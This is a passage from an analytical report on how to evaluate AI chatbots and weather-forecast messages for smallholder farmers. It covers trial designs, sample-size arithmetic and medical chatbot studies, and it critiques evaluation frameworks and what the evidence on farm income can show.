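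Personal advice did not improve knowledge, yields, profits or incomes compared with generic advice, although farmers who got it used slightly less fertiliser and pesticide. This is discouraging for chatbots, since the photos went to real experts. But the farmers who got personal advice didn't find it any more relevant than the other farmers found theirs, which suggests that the service was less personal in practice than intended. In Kenya, one trained farmer in each village handled contact with the service. A chatbot that replies in seconds might hold farmers' attention better. Because both groups got some advice, the trial does not show whether either kind is better than none.

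In both groups, farmers who received and read more messages did better. The researchers conclude that services should work on engagement before personalisation. The farmers who read their messages may just have been keener, but the recommendation is plausible because farmers never hear much of the advice meant for them.

AI can also help write the recorded advice. In a test by PxD, coffee growers who received weekly calls with AI-written advice listened to at least as much of each call as growers who received the usual calls. Using AI could cut the cost of writing advice for many crops and districts, but listening rates don't show whether the advice was as good.

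Human advisers can also be effective. A J-PAL review cites eight studies in which teaching farmers about new practices increased their knowledge and use of them, and in some cases their yields. But traditional extension is expensive. It costs about $35 to persuade one farmer to adopt one practice, compared with about $3.50 for Digital Green's earlier method, in which local farmers demonstrate practices on video (Agrilinks' *Leaping Gender Gaps*). Chatbots cost less per conversation, but a fair comparison would use the cost per farmer who changes a practice because of the chatbot, and measuring that requires a comparison group.

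### Trials under way

Several randomised trials of AI chat advice have started, but their entries give no results yet. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered one in Kenya. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a second trial of the app tested in Kenya, and *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial in northern Nigeria.

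| Trial | Groups | Size | Measures of farm results | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat in Kenya | App installed or not, each with or without a motivational video | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | Productivity and income | March 2027 |
| Farmer.Chat in Ethiopia | No training, training for extension agents, or training plus encouragement to sign farmers up | 317 villages, 2,600 farmers | Productivity, including revenue | January 2028 |
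| AI adviser in Nigeria | Four groups, all with the chatbot | 240 villages | Yield and gross margin | Not stated |

All three assign whole villages, as the Telangana trial did, to limit spillovers. Spillovers are likely with Farmer.Chat, because 79 percent of the Kenyan users surveyed said they had shared its advice in the past month.

Every farmer in the Nigerian trial gets the chatbot, so the trial can compare ways of presenting advice but cannot measure the effect of the chatbot itself. The Ethiopian trial tests whether training the agents is enough, which matters if AIR is right that farmers there mostly use chatbots through agents.

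A pilot in Kenya, which runs until January 2027, assigns local agricultural entrepreneurs and the farmers they serve to an AI service or to business as usual (J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*). One partner is the Kenyan arm of OCP, a large fertiliser producer, so, as with American dealers, it would be worth checking whether the recommended fertiliser rates are higher than an independent agronomist's.

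The main outcomes in the Kenyan Farmer.Chat trial are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and farmers' sense of control over decisions. Income is a secondary outcome. This is reasonable, because the main outcomes should change first and are easier to measure. But the trial could succeed on them without showing that anyone earned more.

The Ethiopian researchers estimate that their trial could detect a change in farm revenue of about 21 percent or more. Ama Krushi increased harvests by about 4 percent. If Farmer.Chat does as well, the trial will probably find no significant effect on revenue, which is also what it would probably find if the app did nothing.

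## Measuring whether deployed advice helps

Few trials of farm advice are large enough to detect a realistic gain in income. For weather forecasts, Aitken and colleagues propose getting around this by counting the farmers who change a decision because of the forecast, instead of measuring yields or profits. Their argument uses the same model as their case for sending probabilities. It assumes that the forecast is calibrated and includes everything farmers think it includes, that farmers understand it, and that one farmer's choices don't affect another's income.

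### What one season can show

Suppose a forecast gives an 80 percent chance of a flood, and a farmer can spend 1,000 rupees to avoid a loss of 5,000 (the rupee figures are invented). Without the forecast he would have done nothing. Acting on it is worth 3,000 rupees on average (0.8 × 5,000 − 1,000), but the result in any single season will be different. If the flood comes, farmers with the forecast end up 4,000 rupees ahead of those without it. If it doesn't, they end up 1,000 rupees behind.

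Adding farmers to the trial does not help, because even a million would only give a more precise measure of one season's result, either the 4,000 or the 1,000 rupees. Evaluators would have to pool results from different years and regions. In this example, it would take about 15 independent seasons with the same forecast to estimate the average gain to within 1,000 rupees. The same argument applies to encouraging results, such as those from Telangana, where the forecast came true.

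Cautious farmers can also gain from a forecast that lowers their average income. Aitken and colleagues prove this with an example. A farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16. The farmer values an income at its square root, so a loss matters more to him the poorer he is. Incomes of 100, 81 and 16 are worth 10, 9 and 4 to him. Without a forecast he skips the insurance, because it would lower his average value from 9 to 8.5.

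The forecast now shows no chance of drought in four years out of five and a 50 percent chance in the other. He buys insurance only in the risky years. His average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but the average value he gets from it rises to 9.3. For him, this is as good as a rise in guaranteed income from 81 to about 86.

A trial that measured only income would miss this benefit and probably show no effect, because hardly any trial could detect a fall of a third of one percent. Evaluators could instead check whether families with the forecast eat better or sell fewer animals after a drought, but in this example they would wait ten years on average for one.

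Evaluators can measure farmers' decisions every season. A farmer who has already made the best choice given her beliefs will switch only if the forecast makes another choice look better. If the forecast is calibrated and she understands it, the new choice is better on average. So a farmer who switches because of the forecast gains on average, and the evaluator does not need to know which choice was right. The number of farmers who switch is a minimum for the number the forecast helps, because a forecast that changes nothing for a farmer this year may help her in another.

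Aitken and colleagues also prove that a test based on decisions detects a useful forecast at least as reliably as a test based on profits. The forecast can affect profits only through what farmers do, and rain, pests and prices add noise. The proof assumes that the evaluator can measure every decision perfectly, which is hard. In Telangana, for example, some households seem to have responded by putting more work into a business off the farm, which an evaluator looking only at farming decisions would miss. But an evaluator who tests many outcomes is likely to find some changes by chance. If the forecast has no effect, testing 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false finding.

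Counting changed decisions also does not measure how much farmers gained. On the example yield curve for maize, a farmer who cuts nitrogen from 191 kg to the best rate of 181 kg gains less than 3 dollars a hectare.

### Changed decisions that do harm

The argument depends heavily on the forecast being calibrated. In the example of Asha, Bala and Chitra, the calibrated forecaster changes only Bala's decisions and saves him 500 rupees a year. The overconfident one changes the decisions of all three but saves them nothing in total. An evaluator who counted changed decisions would rank the overconfident forecaster higher.

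Misunderstanding a forecast can have the same effect. In 1997, many smallholders in Zimbabwe took the forecast to mean there would be no rain at all and planted less. A trial that year would have found a large change in behaviour. The forecast also led banks to lend less, which could harm even farmers who had read it correctly. The model rules out such harm by assumption.

Sellers have an interest in changing farmers' decisions. If a fertiliser dealer persuades a maize grower to apply too much, the grower loses money. The dealer's advice would still do well on a measure of whether advice changes decisions, and it would do better if the dealer were more persuasive.

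The argument does not apply to chatbots as it stands. A calibrated forecast has a known relationship to the weather, but a chatbot's answer naming one disease and one spray has no known relationship to the crop's actual disease or the right treatment. Half of the Kenyan Farmer.Chat users did something that at least partly matched its advice. This shows they trusted the app enough to act, but they would have done the same with a confident wrong answer.

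Changed decisions are therefore good evidence that advice helps only if a separate check shows the advice is right. That check is easy for rain forecasts, because anyone can compare an archive of forecasts with rain-gauge records. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis requires finding out what was wrong with the crop. The direction of the changes can also help show whether farmers understood the advice. In Telangana, farmers who had expected early rain cut back and those who had expected late rain expanded, which would be unlikely if they had misread the forecast.

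### How many farmers a trial needs

The statistical case for measuring decisions is easier to accept than the theoretical one. A common rule of thumb for the number of farmers in each of two groups is:

Farmers per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

To have an 80 percent chance of finding a true difference at the 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² farmers per group. Farm profits vary so much that a standard deviation as large as the average profit is realistic. Detecting a 5 percent gain in profit then takes 16 × (1 ÷ 0.05)², or 6,400 farmers per group. If the trial instead measures whether farmers use a practice, and the advice raises the share who do from 40 to 50 percent, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and just under 400 farmers per group are enough.

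Both figures assume that researchers assign farmers to groups individually. Trials usually assign whole villages to limit spillovers, and neighbours have similar weather, soil and prices, so each additional farmer in a village adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of farmers per village and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between villages. With ten farmers per village and a ρ of 0.1, the samples nearly double, to about 12,000 and 750 per group, though ρ could be higher for profits.

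If only half the farmers offered the service use it, the average gain halves and the sample needed to detect it quadruples. Detecting an average gain of 2.5 percent takes 25,600 farmers per group, before any correction for similarities among farmers in the same village.

Small trials can also mislead when their results are statistically significant. With 400 farmers per group and the same variation in profits, a difference has to reach about 14 percent to be significant. If the true gain is 5 percent, only about one trial in ten will get a significant result, and that result will overstate the gain nearly threefold. If journals and funders mostly notice significant results, the published gains will be too large.

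India's monsoon messages are an extreme case. They cost about 2.7 US cents per farmer in 2025, including making and testing the forecasts, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). A return of 100 to 1 would need an average gain of only $2.70 per farmer. If farm profits averaged $1,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, a trial would need more than two million farmers in each group to detect that gain. No survey could be that large, so nobody is likely to confirm or refute the claimed return directly.

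### Five trials out of six

The Innovation Commission reports that farmers changed their behaviour in response to forecasts in five of six randomised trials. The six appear to be the trials in Telangana, Pakistan, Maharashtra, Colombia, Ghana and Benin, with Maharashtra as the exception. In Ghana, farmers in villages that received forecasts by text message planted and applied fertiliser and pesticide on days when light rain was forecast. In Benin, farmers in villages that received text forecasts spent less on labour and had higher yields.

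Chance is unlikely to explain this count. If each trial had tested six unrelated practices, a useless forecast would appear to change at least one practice in about a quarter of trials, but the probability of this happening in five of six trials would be less than 1%. Counting unpublished trials could lower the share. The count also treats changes in land and crops in Telangana the same as choosing a dry day to irrigate, and it doesn't show whether the changes were worth making.

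The commission's evidence on profits and costs is weaker. It lists five trials that estimate profit gains or cost savings, four of which found gains of 5 to 141 dollars per farmer. For the fifth, in Telangana, it cites food consumption and the welfare index instead of profit. The commission acknowledges that one of the four estimates, a saving of about 103 dollars in labour costs in the Colombian trial, is imprecise. Another of the four, the Ama Krushi trial in Odisha, tested recorded farming advice. The commission puts the average gain in that trial at 4.50 to 13 dollars per farmer, and at 30 to 47 dollars in areas with too much rain, but the trial's researchers called the effect on profit uncertain.

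The Pakistani trial is also among the four, although its own profit estimate was negative and farmers who got the calls spent more on inputs. The commission may have used the estimated gain in revenue, or the value of inputs that did not wash away. In its conclusion, it reports that multiple trials find benefits of 5 to 141 dollars, without mentioning how imprecise the estimates are, and adds that many investments in forecasts probably return more than 100 to 1. The commission's secretariat works from the University of Chicago laboratory whose staff helped produce the Indian forecasts, so it is not a neutral judge.

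Farmers usually respond to forecasts they trust, but researchers have rarely been able to tell whether those farmers earned more, because most of the trials were too small. The results are compatible with either modest average gains or none.

### Patients with chatbots

Medicine has better evidence on how test scores relate to results with real users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name medical conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. About three quarters, chosen at random, could talk to one of three chatbots. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

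When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 34.5 percent of the time. So some of the drop in accuracy came before the model had the facts, and more came after it had made a correct suggestion.

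In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants also struggled to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. In the participants' final answers, 39 percent of the conditions were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

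The comparison group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming conditions correctly, and did about equally well at choosing what to do. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no help at all could have made the chatbots look better. For farmers, the equivalent comparison is with the neighbours, radio programmes, pesticide shops and ordinary internet searches they already use.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Some models scored over 80 percent on licensing-exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of their users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, but their success on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it.

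The gap is probably smaller today, because the study used 2024 models such as GPT-4o. The scoring may also exaggerate it. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. Participants were also not ill, and sick people might try harder. But newer models will still miss a key fact that the user leaves out, unless they ask for it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces this failure to training, which teaches a model to continue the text in front of it rather than notice what is missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start from a case someone has already organised, and instead tests whether models ask the key questions first.

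*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which a language model did help. Of the 68 students who diagnosed difficult cases, those with the model got the top diagnosis right 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for those without it. On one rare disease the figures were 85 percent and zero. The students knew which details matter and the cases were too hard for them to manage alone, whereas Bean's participants had common conditions that an internet search handles fairly well. Farm chatbots may likewise help most with unfamiliar pests, and with users such as extension agents who know what to describe.

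### Better decisions, same outcomes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without an AI tool that warns clinicians of possible errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a Kenyan trial that measured both decisions and outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care.

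According to expert reviewers of their records, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of making an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of patients whose officers didn't have the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, by about five per 1,000 patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

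The trial was too small to settle the question. By the same rule of thumb, detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent takes about 11,000 patients per group, and this trial analysed about 4,700. If decisions are the right thing to measure, the better diagnoses would be enough to call the tool a success, and the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes the tool as improving clinical decision-making.

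However, the reviewers graded what the officers wrote down, and a tool that checks records for mistakes can improve the record without changing the treatment. The researchers found no clear improvement in actual care, such as antibiotic and malaria prescriptions or treatment for high blood pressure. Surveys of farmers carry the same risk. A farmer who has just received advice on spacing rice plants knows what answer the interviewer hopes for, so measuring the spacing in the field would be safer.

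### Checks before a trial

Several cheaper methods can find a failure before anyone pays for a large trial, but each tests only some of the steps between advice and benefit.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores weighted by users' costs | Errors and overconfidence at the probabilities where users act | Everything after the forecast goes out |
| A baseline that includes what users know | Forecasts that add nothing new | Whether anyone understands or uses them |
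| Records of arrival and understanding | Late, unread or misread messages | Whether the advice was right |
| Randomised trial measuring decisions | Whether advice changes what people do | Whether the change was for the better |
| Randomised trial measuring income | Whether people gained that season | Small gains, and other kinds of season |

Weighting a score by users' costs requires only past forecasts and a survey of what precautions cost. The forecaster who gives 30 or 70 percent and the one who gives 10 or 60 percent have the same Brier skill, and they save farmers the same amount on average if Asha, Bala and Chitra each represent a third of a district. If half the farmers are like Asha, a quarter like Bala and a quarter like Chitra, the first forecaster saves them an average of 125 rupees a year and the second saves them 150. A ministry could choose between providers this way. The Innovation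 Commission wants a shared system for testing forecasts on what farmers need, perhaps run by the World Meteorological Organization.

Recording when messages arrived would have shown which of India's 2025 messages reached farmers after the rain had started. Testing whether people understand a message is also cheap, because a provider can send two wordings to random groups and phone a few hundred people in each. Focus groups in India found percentages easier to follow when they came with a count out of 100, according to the Innovation Commission.

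For generative AI, the most widely promoted scheme has four stages. The Agency Fund, a charitable funder, developed it with J-PAL and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* puts a question to each stage:

1. Does the model give the desired responses?
2. Does the product lead to meaningful interactions?
3. Does it support what users think, feel and do?
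4. Does access to it improve people's lives?

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds a minimum requirement for each stage. In the first, the model must pass a safety measure and one or two others on at least 30 to 50 sample exchanges with ideal answers. The second requires a record of how many people use the product once and how many come back. The third requires one measure of behaviour and one early warning sign of harm. The fourth requires a comparison group large enough to measure the main outcomes.

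Fifty exchanges are too few to rule out dangerous advice. A model that gives no dangerous answers in 50 tries could still give them up to 6 percent of the time, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Six percent of the 16 million interactions Farmer.Chat has logged would be nearly a million. A safety test for pesticide doses would need thousands of questions, including badly worded ones.

Bad advice can also pass the second and third stages, because a chatbot that is pleasant, confident and wrong will keep its users and change what they do. Only the fourth stage, or the first if experts check the answers, can detect it. The playbook suggests combining measures of use and behaviour into an index that stands in for long-term outcomes until data on those outcomes are available. The index's accuracy depends on the earlier trials that linked the measures to the outcomes. If those trials tested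 honest advice, the index will overrate advice meant to sell products.

In practice the stages overlap, as they did for Farmer.Chat. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports 1.6 million users in six countries. Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent, and free data was associated with a 31 percent rise in questions. In one test on crop advice, the model's recall, the share of the correct response it retrieves, rose from 0.26 to just over 0.5. The app reached these users while that work was unfinished and its randomised trials had no results.

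There is a reasonable case for this order. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact trials too early, and in IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact*, Temina Madon of the Agency Fund says that many organisations turn to randomised trials before they understand how people use their product. A trial of an app that farmers cannot sign up for wastes money. But once a service has reached everyone, there is no comparison group, and a funder who has paid for expansion has less reason to find out whether it worked. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends involving evaluators in the design as early as possible.

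### Randomising the rollout

Governments can keep measuring whether a service helps after they expand it if they leave out a small random group each year, much as Odisha left some blocks out of its monsoon calls. If India's agriculture ministry withheld messages from a random 5 percent of the 3,196 blocks that the 2026 AI forecasts covered, it would have about 160 blocks for comparison, and it could choose a new group every year.

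Suppose that average yields, after adjusting for past harvests, vary between blocks by 20 percent (an invented figure). One season of data would then be enough to detect a gain of about 4.5 percent, and ten seasons a gain of about 1.4 percent. Satellite estimates or official crop records would keep the cost down, although both are noisy. Ten seasons would also include both right and wrong forecasts, which the Telangana trial could not, and whole blocks are large enough to capture some of the effects on wages.

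Withholding the messages would be wrong if researchers already knew that they helped. Since they do not, it is reasonable to hold a lottery that leaves each block out only about once in 20 years and could protect farmers from years of harmful advice. The ministry should still send everyone warnings of floods and other threats to life. Farmers in the held-back blocks could get the forecast from the radio or a relative, so the comparison would measure what the messages add to other sources.

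Chatbots are harder to withhold from a comparison group, because anyone can install an app. Researchers can instead encourage use in randomly chosen villages, through training sessions or free data, and compare them with villages that get no encouragement. Digital Green's trials in Kenya and Ethiopia do something similar. The model behind the app will also change during a trial. The Center for Global Development recommends testing one frozen version or a few. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it keeps farmers on an outdated model, and the tested product may no longer exist when the results come out. Alternatively, researchers can randomise access to the service while its developers keep improving it, and record which version answered each question. The trial would then measure whether the service helps farmers, and quick comparisons between versions could show whether each update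 was an improvement.
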